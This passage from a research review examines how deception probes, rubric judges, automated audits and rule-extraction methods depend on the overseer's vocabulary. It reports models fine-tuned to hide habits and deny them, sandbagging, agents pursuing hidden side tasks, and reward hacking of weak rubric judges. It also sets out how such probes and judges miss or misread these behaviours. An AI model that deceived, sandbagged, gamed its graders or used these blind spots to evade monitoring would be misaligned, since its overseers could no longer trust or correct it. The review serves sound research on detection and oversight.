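A search that used labels from the test sets found that 8 to 15 of these directions were enough. A probe fitted to role-play on those directions alone reached 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.832 on sandbagging. Because this oracle result also depends on test labels, Yoo and Skapars tried choosing directions without them. They showed a language model the examples with the highest and lowest values on each direction, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would carry over to new settings. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated directions scored 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 78% and 25%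 of the gap to the oracle. Descriptions in ordinary words helped to repair a poor fit, at least for one small model and one training set.

Collecting more examples of the same kind is less promising. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes for four models to detect lies told on instruction from a system prompt. With the most data and the fullest access to activations, AUC averaged 0.99 on further lies of that kind and 0.67 on three other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user states a harmful purpose. Adding transcripts kept raising AUC on the instructed lies, but AUC on the other kinds held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then slipped.

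The worst result was for models that switch to a different multiple-choice answer under pressure, with an AUC of 0.49 on Llama. Mislabeled transcripts may explain part of this. When Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the Llama transcripts in this set, its judgments differed from 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest replies. Even if every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would have an AUC of about 0.77, so bad labels can't explain the whole failure.

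Cooney and colleagues also tested probes on lies that came from training rather than from a prompt. They fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden habit, such as inventing citations on AI safety, and to deny it when asked. They kept only the denials that the model's written reasoning showed to be lies. Median balanced accuracy for the Apollo-style probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these denials. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, which suggests that the drop came partly from a poorly placed threshold and partly from worse ranking. Balanced accuracy for the researchers' own probe, which reads activations while the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

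They also tested one of the habits, secretly knowing the user's gender, by giving the model instructions in a prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The Apollo-style probe still scored at chance, so it failed on this type of secret whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 with the prompt, so fine-tuning seems to have caused the drop in its score.

Probes do better with far broader training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehood and trained larger probes that read several layers and many tokens at once. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the work by Cooney and colleagues. AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with gender secrets. It was only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics, but Hollinsworth and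 colleagues found signs that this model may not believe it has the goal when asked. If so, its denial isn't a knowing falsehood and the probe was right not to flag it. The best probes also reached 0.987 on a test in which agents pursue a hidden side task, and their performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

This is the strongest evidence that one label can cover many kinds of lie. However, the probes depended partly on the overseer's vocabulary. After each action, the researchers inserted a question and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". In one environment they asked "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", because less specific questions produced false alarms in long runs. An overseer can ask that question only after thinking of side tasks. In the other environment, the choice of question made little difference for larger models,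 so the dependence may weaken as models improve.

### When a probe tracks something else

A probe named after a familiar concept can also score well while tracking something else. In an early case involving sentiment, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). One of its 4,096 units classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units together. OpenAI, in its announcement *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), credited that unit with "almost all of the sentiment signal".

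Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted the sentiment neuron and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the same film reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On a set of shorter reviews, 100 neurons picked at random usually did better than the sentiment neuron. They also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of the short reviews, which cut the accuracy of a classifier using all the neurons' final values from 91.76% to 52.17%. The values people had described as a review's sentiment largely reflected the sentiment of its last few words.

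A probe may also learn a task by itself, whatever the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained a second probe to predict these tags. The second probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about what the activations represent.

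*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such random tasks may be trivial and unlike real language. Researchers still use random controls, and can design them to test a specific alternative explanation. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether inserting an internal state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe might predict success from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes did better than their controls.

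A simple linear probe for broken instructions can be highly selective, so a control task with random labels would not reveal the problem in the two-number example. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes for such problems. In one test, the model has to work out 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true reply, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the false one, "[11]", follows it. In another, the model plays one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as an astrologer or a medieval physician. The researchers first took true replies from the ordinary assistant and false ones from the character. They then put both under the character's prompt, so that a probe could no longer use the prompt to tell them apart. The AUCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

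| What the probe's training data contrasts | True and false replies under different prompts | Both under the character's prompt | True reply breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest chat replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
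| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance on the bracket test, and the eighth did not only because its scores tended to be reversed. The probe with by far the most training data did worst. The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data includes questions that the model is told to answer wrongly, so that the true answer and the obedient answer differ. They designed the probe with the bracket test in mind, so its perfect score there proves little. Its score of 0.976 is more telling, because no characters appear in its training data.

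*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar weakness in probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions. The probes still distinguished the two instructions when the reply contained no claim that could be a lie. Obedience may also explain an odd result from Natarajan and colleagues, whose version of the Apollo probe flagged a truthful answer about Boeing's 737 MAX. The model had been told to protect the company's reputation, so it disobeyed by answering truthfully.

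To find a rival explanation of this kind, someone must first think of the concept it involves. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues built around a suspected rival, but its AUC was 0.171 when both replies were given under the character's prompt. They conclude that further confounders probably remain unidentified.

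### Which misses a better label would fix

Most of these failures come from misapplying a term. Sandbagging and denying a hidden goal are deception on any ordinary definition, and Yoo and Skapars found the signal for sandbagging in the activations. The probes that confuse falsehood with disobedience also have an adequate label. The remedy in each case is better training examples, and the results with broad data suggest that it can work. Collecting examples of everything a word like "deception" covers is harder than writing the label.

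In the used-car reply, by contrast, a probe for knowing falsehoods may be working as designed when it does not flag a statement that is misleading but true, because its label doesn't cover such statements. More examples of falsehood would not help, so the company has to add a second concept to its list. Sometimes the type of failure depends on what the company thinks its probe detects. If its only probe is for overt lies, a missed concealment comes from an unlisted term, but if the company calls that probe a deception detector, the miss comes from a misapplied term.

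A company could respond with several narrow probes, one for each kind of deception it fears. Natarajan and colleagues recommend starting from a specific threat and suggest combining specialised probes, though they did not test a combination. This is reasonable when the company already knows which kinds of deception to look for. Probes take little compute to run, and because the types overlap, fewer than 16 probes might be enough. False alarms add up across probes, as they do across a monitor's checks, but overlapping probes would raise fewer than independent ones. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms further, but the probes would then miss more deception.

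Such a set still covers only what is on the list. The 1991 taxonomy describes deception by people, and sandbagging is not one of its 16 headings. Probes aimed at concealment, the nearest heading, detected sandbagging best, with an AUC of 0.657. A behaviour that isn't close to anything on the list might be harder to detect, but these experiments can't measure how often that happens, because every test set consists of behaviour that someone had already named and labelled.

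## Writing rubric criteria and scoring against them

A company can cover a new kind of deception in a rubric by adding one sentence, which a language-model judge can apply at once, whereas detecting it with a probe requires collecting new training examples. Gaps in a rubric should therefore be easy to fill, but only once someone has thought of the missing criterion.

### How a worse answer can score higher

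Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula for a weighted rubric. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets g_k to 1 if the criterion's description fits the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The score is

R = [Σ w_k·g_k over positive weights + Σ |w_k|·(1 − g_k) over negative weights] / Σ |w_k|

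An answer earns points for doing what it should and for avoiding what it shouldn't, and its total score is always between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a mild fever at home, and the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Fits answer A | Fits answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest and fluids | 5 | yes | yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | no | yes |
| Recommends leftover antibiotics | −2 | no | no |

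Answer A scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7, and answer B scores (5 + 3 + 2)/10 = 1. But answer B also includes advice to take twice the safe dose of paracetamol, so it is much worse than answer A. No criterion covers doses, so the judge can't deduct points for this.

The company could add a fourth criterion, "recommends an unsafe dose", with a weight of −10. Answer A would then score 17/20 = 0.85 and answer B 10/20 = 0.5. With a weight of −3 the two would tie, and with a smaller penalty answer B would still win, even though the rubric lists its fault.

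Judges can also misapply a rubric's terms. If a third answer says only "look after yourself", a judge might wrongly credit it with explaining when to see a doctor. A better judge would avoid that mistake but would still give answer B its original score, because answer B meets all three criteria. The rubric doesn't list answer B's fault, just as OpenAI's launch checks didn't list sycophancy.

### Errors by the judge

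Mahmoud and colleagues tried to measure these two problems separately. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric from the RubricHub collection. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other settings the same. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Before training, the weak judge's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge's matched on 92.1% in both subjects.

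With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters) exploited the weak judge's errors at a similarly increasing rate.

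The researchers sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the judge treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated. In 29.4%, the answer dealt with a related topic or concept instead of the one required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Some of these mistakes look avoidable through better wording, since a company can split a criterion with two requirements into two criteria.

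The figures for the strong judge may overstate its errors, because the panel may be wrong when the two disagree. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. The weak judge matched them less well, and results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, provide outside evidence that training against it did damage. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

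Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the model when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judge's score was still at or near its maximum when training ended. Developers could use the measure to decide when to stop training. But it compares the model's usual answers with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't directly detect a fault that the rubric omits.

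### Faults the rubrics hardly counted

To look for such faults, the researchers compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The three panel models judged each pair with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

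| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is what the rubrics gave points for. The researchers had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for these questions. Criteria for things to include, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to consult a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for things to avoid, such as false statements, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first group to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the second to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers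 grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Human-written rubrics show the same imbalance. In HealthBench's rubrics, 76.1% of the weight is on things to include and 22.5% on things to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because people can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could be misleading, padded or subtly wrong.

The vocabulary did include factual error, however. Criteria for checking it carried 3.6% of the weight, and the trained model satisfied slightly more of them than the original did. Its rating for factual correctness was lower, but that rating was based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. Longer answers contain more claims, and so more false ones even if the error rate stays the same. When the researchers followed individual questions through training, answers that satisfied more of the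 "include" criteria did contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The model may therefore have become much wordier without making errors at a higher rate, though a patient would still read more false statements.

"Rubric-free" is also a loose description of the second set of judgments. The judges had to rate five named qualities (the first five in the table) before giving an overall score, and they were told to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The comparison is therefore between a detailed vocabulary written for each question and a short one used for every question, and it would miss a fault that neither covers. Every judge was a language model, and no human rated these pairs of answers. The evidence about weights is correlational, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once. They leave a direct test, which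 would put more weight on faults and train again, for later work.

With the rubrics unchanged, replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The weak judge's errors therefore probably did more harm in these runs than the gaps and weights in the rubrics. As judges improve, the rubrics will account for a larger share of any remaining harm.

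### Criteria that reward a false claim

A rubric written by a model can also contain a criterion that is wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with questions that nobody could honestly answer from the evidence supplied. One question required a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence gave no such probability and included no trials on preventing infection. A rubric by Claude Sonnet nevertheless awarded full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", treating a lack of trials as proof of no effect, and it took marks off for uncertain language. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence supported no figure scored 36.

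The researchers had eleven models write rubrics for 150 such questions. Another model then saw each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well on it. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as an honest one and violated a separate list of permitted and prohibited claims. The answers exploited 8% of the best model's rubrics and 26% of the worst model's.

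They also tested a harder set of 45 questions, chosen because earlier rubrics had often failed on them. The best model's rate on this set was 36%, but none of the 45 rubrics based on the lists of permitted and prohibited claims was exploitable. Evidently, someone who already knows which unsupported claim to look for can write a criterion against it. The rates depend heavily on how the answers are checked. For one model's rubrics on the harder set, changing the set-up that checked for prohibited claims raised the rate from 33.3% to 75.6% or 66.7%, depending on the replacement, although the rubrics, answers and scores stayed the same.

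### Finding criteria by reading outputs

Researchers had noticed before these experiments that people struggle to write a full list of criteria in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool to help developers evaluate language model outputs. A model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and the model then writes several possible automatic checks for each. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

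Nine industry practitioners tried the tool. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also worked out what their criteria were by grading. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining the criteria afterward, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift and concluded that nobody can settle all the criteria before looking at outputs. Nine people and one kind of tool are a narrow basis for such a general claim, but it fits the medical results, where someone who had read only the original model's short answers would have had little reason to write a criterion against padding.

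In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models to write criteria for tasks in nutrition or mathematics teaching. Each wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then revised them after reading three outputs. The criteria changed after this reading, as Shankar and colleagues had found. They also became more similar across the groups, because experts, lay users and models all added criteria about features explicitly present in those outputs.

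Some criteria that seem like discoveries may therefore only fit the sample. If all three diet plans include a shopping list, a reader may add "includes a shopping list" without having learned anything about good diet plans. And if all three share a mistake, the reader may accept it as normal. Szymanski and colleagues warn mainly about relying on models alone, which could reinforce errors in the outputs and overfit the criteria to flawed answers. The people in the study added criteria in response to errors or omissions they noticed, but the models did not. A simple precaution is to check that each new criterion still separates good answers from bad ones in outputs its author has not seen.

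Experts have less need to see outputs before writing criteria. The dietitians often wrote their most specific criteria from the prompt alone, including limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein, while the models' criteria tended to repeat the prompt's wording. A rubric that a model writes before anyone has seen an output therefore lacks both sources of new concepts: expert knowledge and examples.

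### Audits with fixed scoring dimensions

Developers also use lists of criteria to look for bad behaviour in general. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates such audits. One language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the user and any software tools involved. The target model responds over many turns, and a judge then scores the transcript, by default on 38 dimensions. These include unprompted sycophancy, cooperation with human misuse and a general dimension called "concerning". Petri's developers offer the dimensions as examples and encourage users to change them.

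In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) examined how much Petri's default dimensions reveal. They ran Petri on eight Norwergian safety and legal scenarios, using ordinary models and versions of the same models whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. They also compared a small ordinary model with a larger one. Of the 38 dimensions, 13 never registered anything, and eight did so in fewer than 5% of transcripts. Three more registered regularly but barely differed between the models. The remaining 14 differed clearly, but four of them did so only between the small model and the large one, so ten distinguished a safe model from its unsafe version.

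The 14 active dimensions also overlapped. Four statistical combinations of them captured 80% of the variation in their scores. Under these conditions, the working vocabulary was much smaller than the full list of 38.

The dimension "concerning" separated safe from unsafe models almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.99. "Unprompted bizarre behaviour" sounds more specific, but its AUCs were 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 for three sizes of model, and it seemed to reflect capability instead of safety. A broad term can apparently detect a large difference even when nobody has specified what that difference consists of. But removing a model's refusals is a crude change, so this result is weak evidence that "concerning" would catch a subtle fault. A high score for "concerning" also gives little indication of what to fix.

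The 13 dimensions that scored at the bottom of the scale may still be useful. Such a score could mean that the model lacks the tendency, that the judge missed it, or that the eight scenarios never elicited it.

The auditor's instructions strongly affect what behavior appears in an audit. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Some auditors got no extra material. Others could consult a real codebase for inspiration, or the abstract of a related benchmark and transcripts of the target model on it. The table shows average reward-hacking scores on a scale from 1 to 10, each based on about 20 audits.

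| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

In the last row, the same target looks almost free of reward hacking or thoroughly prone to it, depending on what the auditor had read. The codebase may have restricted the auditor's choice of scenario, or it may have made the task realistic enough for the target to behave better. Most of the transcripts' effect came from the abstract, since scores rose nearly as much when Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone. The abstract described the behaviour and how a test might provoke it, which seems to have helped the auditor build a scenario that provoked it.

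The result did not extend to sycophancy or harmful compliance, on which neither kind of material had a consistent effect. With another team's instructions for provoking reward hacking, transcripts made no difference, but a library of codebases again lowered the scores for three of the four pairs. An audit score therefore means little without a record of the auditor's model and instructions. The choice of words affects such an audit through both the description that guides the auditor and the dimensions that the judge scores.

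### Three remedies for an incomplete rubric

The easiest remedy keeps the criteria as written. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step, using the same remaining criteria for all answers to a question. For instance, a model may learn to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary because the judge accepts this as "well-organized". With dropout, the model gets no reward for this habit on the steps that leave that criterion out.

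GPT-4o-mini judged the models during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them on separate benchmarks. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The peak score changed much less, from 31.2 to 31.5 in medicine and from 67.5 to 69.8 in science. Dropping criteria mainly slowed the decline after the peak, so stopping training at the peak would have achieved much of the same benefit. For the smallest model, dropping half the criteria made no difference in medicine. Dropping similarly worded criteria together worked better, because a near-copy of a dropped criterion could otherwise keep rewarding the same trick.

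Dropout cannot add a concept that the rubric lacks. In the fever example, answer B does at least as well as answer A on each of the three criteria, so no subset of them would put A ahead. Dropout also doesn't change the average balance between criteria. If each criterion has the same chance f of being removed, an answer's average advantage over its rivals, before the training method rescales it, is 1 − f times what it would have been without dropout. Dropout does add noise, and the noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion.

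Reweighting criteria changes the balance between them but also works only with existing concepts. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested a method called POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a model's sampled answers differ most. In medicine, it scored 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 for no intervention. They suspect that it put more pressure on the criteria the model was learning to exploit. A different reweighting, with more weight on factual errors, might have helped the medical model in the earlier experiment, because its rubrics already included some criteria for them. It would not help with the paracetamol dose, because no criterion covers it.

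Repairing a rubric before training can fill such a gap. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write an answer that satisfies every criterion but contains a serious fault. If a second check confirms the fault, a repair step revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change. The process runs for up to seven rounds. In the paper's simplest example, the rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, and the model's answer adds that Paris is in Asia. The repaired rubric includes a check for that mistake.

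The rubrics were tested on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.11% of the time, the best rival method 73.97%, and the repaired rubrics 77.09%. Accuracy for the repaired rubrics fell to 71.69% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an answer, and to 72.80% when it wrote an ordinary answer without a deliberate fault.

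Models trained against the repaired rubrics ranked first in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, though some margins were small. On one length-corrected measure, a 3-billion-parameter model won 24.34% of comparisons after training with the repaired rubrics, 22.84% after training with the best rival's rubrics, and 15.62% before training. This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since the researchers did not track the gap between the training score and an independent one.

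Most repairs seem to have sharpened or replaced old criteria. On one group of test questions, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66 as accuracy rose. The method can add a concept to a rubric only if the attacker thinks of the fault and the checker recognises it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used the same model as attacker and checker, and also to write and repair the rubric. Repair is therefore well suited to adding unlisted terms, which the model knows but left out. It would probably miss a fault for which the model has no concept, even after all seven rounds.

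If the rubric is extended during training, its writers don't have to imagine every fault beforehand, because the model's answers supply real examples. Mahmoud and colleagues cite methods that add criteria by comparing pairs of answers as training goes on. They recommend updating rubrics this way as a next step, but they kept the rubrics fixed in their experiments, so their results don't show how much of the lost quality it would recover. The approach could have caught the padding in the medical answers, which became obvious only as the answers grew. But it works only after a fault has begun to appear, and a person or model still has to notice the fault. Comparing two answers won't reveal a fault they share.

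## Extracting rules from behaviour in a fixed set of terms

Rule extraction starts with an AI system's behaviour and looks for a rule that explains it, such as "the agent can't move left when a skull is beside it". This differs from probes and rubrics, which check the behaviour for a concept chosen in advance. If the vocabulary lacks the right term, the search may find no rule, or a wrong one that fits the evidence.

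### Searching for a missing condition

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to explain a game-playing agent's plans to people who can't read its internal model. One test case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character crosses platforms and ladders to collect treasure. On the first screen, the agent plans to climb down to the lowest platform, jump over a skull and go on to a key. A user asks why it doesn't walk left instead of jumping. The system can try this in its simulator and find that the move fails, but the simulator records the game as a string of memory values, which the user can't interpret.

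The explanation has to use concepts the user already has, such as "on a ladder" or "holding the key". For each concept, someone collects game states with and without it, and the system trains a classifier to tell them apart. Each state then becomes a list of the concepts present in it. The researchers also add the negation of every concept, so ten concepts become twenty.

Next, the system looks for a missing precondition, a concept that must be present for the action to work but was absent when it failed.

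1. List every concept that is absent from the state where the action failed.
2. Sample another state close to the agent's plan or the user's alternative, and try the action there.
3. If the action works, strike out every concept that is absent from this state, since the action evidently doesn't need it.
4. Repeat until the sampling budget runs out or the list is empty.

Let C be the vocabulary and C(s) the concepts present in state s. The set of candidate explanations starts as H = C \ C(s_fail), where s_fail is the state in which the action failed. For each state s in which the action succeeded, the system replaces H with H ∩ C(s). If a concept remains in H, the system gives it as the explanation, for example that moving left requires that there is no skull on the left. If H becomes empty, the system reports that its concept list is incomplete.

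The search can return an empty list even when the vocabulary contains the right concepts, because it assumes that an action's preconditions are single concepts joined by "and". If an action works whenever either of two concepts is present, the search removes each one after a success without it, and soon both are gone. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that adding the compound concept "A or B" solves this. But twenty concepts form 190 pairs, and each added compound is another candidate that might stay on the list by chance.

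A similar search handles alternatives that work but have too high a cost. In the researchers' example, attacking the skull has a cost of at least 500 when the skull is on the agent's left, while the agent's entire plan has a cost of 20. The system looks for a small set of concepts that explains the high cost, and reports a gap in the vocabulary if the full set of concepts can't explain it.

### Results with a complete vocabulary

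In the simple version of the search, a single classifier error can eliminate the correct precondition. If a classifier misses its concept in 1% of states, it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 successes. Sreedharan and colleagues saw this happen with some of their less accurate classifiers, which eliminated the correct precondition and left an empty list, the same result that signals an incomplete vocabulary. They therefore switched to a version that adjusts its confidence in each concept after every success and drops a concept only when confidence falls below 0.01.

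This version found the right concept in all four Montezuma cases and in variants of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Its confidence was just above 0.5 for the three cases on the first Montezuma screen, because their concepts, such as "not on the rope", are present in almost every state. If confidence starts at 0.5 and a concept is present in a share p of all states, n successes that contain it raise confidence to 1/(1 + pⁿ). Ten successes raise it to 0.999 for a concept present in half of all states, but a hundred raise it only to 0.525 for one present in 99.9% of states.

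Nineteen of 20 students found an explanation that named the missing concept more useful than a plain statement of which action had failed and where. For cost explanations, the figure was 16 of 20 in the main results and 14 of 20 in the appendix. In another experiment, students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. When a push failed, one group saw the missing concept, and the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that matter most to a trained agent. The 23 players who saw concepts took 44 seconds to finish on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw maps.

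In all these tests, however, the vocabulary contained the concept the search needed. The results are good evidence that a correct rule in familiar words is useful, but they don't measure how reliably the system detects when a concept is missing.

### Two searches with a term missing

A vocabulary might cover platforms, ladders and the key but have no term for the skull. Suppose the agent is on the lowest platform, with the skull immediately to its left, and fails to move left. Four concepts in the vocabulary are absent from this state: "on the top platform", "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "not on the lowest platform". The table shows two searches that differ only in the second success they happen to sample.

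| Stage | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| After a success on the top platform, without the key | "on the top platform", "not on the lowest platform" | "on the top platform", "not on the lowest platform" |
| Next success sampled | on the lowest platform, with the skull far away | on a middle platform |
| Candidates left | none | "not on the lowest platform" |
| Result | reports an incomplete vocabulary | returns a false rule |

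The first search detects the gap. The second produces the rule that the agent can move left only when it is off the lowest platform, which fits the failure and both successes. A successful move left on the lowest platform would refute this rule, but the sampler may not find one. It takes random steps from states in the plan, and many of those states on the lowest platform could be right beside the skull.

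The confidence score makes this problem worse because it can rate a false rule above true ones. If 60% of sampled states are off the lowest platform and the search finds ten successes, all off that platform, the formula gives the false rule a confidence of 0.994. The true rules on the first Montezuma screen scored little more than 0.5. The formula assumes that an irrelevant concept is as common among successes as elsewhere. That assumption fails when a listed concept tends to occur with the unlisted condition that matters.

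More sampling often helps. If 1% of possible successes lack the surviving concept, the false rule has a 37% chance of passing a test against 100 random successes, but less than a 1% chance of passing one against 500. More sampling doesn't help if the successes that would refute the rule lie outside the sampled area. Sreedharan and colleagues deliberately sample only near the plan and the alternative so that a simple rule can be accurate there, but that rule may be false elsewhere in the game.

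Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, warn about the same error in systems that interpret human input, such as demonstrations. A system may settle on a hypothesis stated in its existing concepts when it needs a new concept. They suggest that the system should always keep some uncertainty about what it has learned. In the second search, that would mean allowing that the real condition might be an unlisted one that coincides with being off the lowest platform.

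They call bringing the two vocabularies together "vocabulary reconciliation". It includes adding a person's concepts to the system's list (for unlisted terms), teaching the person new concepts (for missing terms), and correcting disagreements about when a concept applies (for misapplied terms).

### Asking what differs between two states

When a user knows the right concept but forgot to list it, a well-chosen question may be enough to bring it out. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, propose showing the user the state where the action failed next to one where it worked, and asking for a concept that is absent from the first and present in the second. The system then shows more states where the action worked. If the concept is absent from any of them, the user picks a different concept. Otherwise the system keeps showing such states until there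 are enough examples to be confident in the concept.

They recommend choosing successes that closely resemble the failure, so that the user has fewer differences to consider. In the Montezuma example, the user might see the agent on the same spot twice, once with the skull beside it and once with the skull several steps away, which makes the answer obvious.

As proposed, though, the system would ask only after finding its vocabulary insufficient, so it would ask after the first search but not after the second, where a rule survived. A safer procedure would look for a close match to the failure even when some rule fits. In the second search, the closest match would be a success on the lowest platform, which would refute the false rule before the user had said anything. An overseer of a coding agent could similarly compare a good run and a bad run that have the same description.

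Concepts that the user doesn't have are harder to handle. The user may lack a concept because they aren't an expert, or because the system has learned about something new. The system would then have to teach the concept and find an intuitive name for it, and Sreedharan and colleagues know of no general method for this.

### Principles that reconstruct preferences

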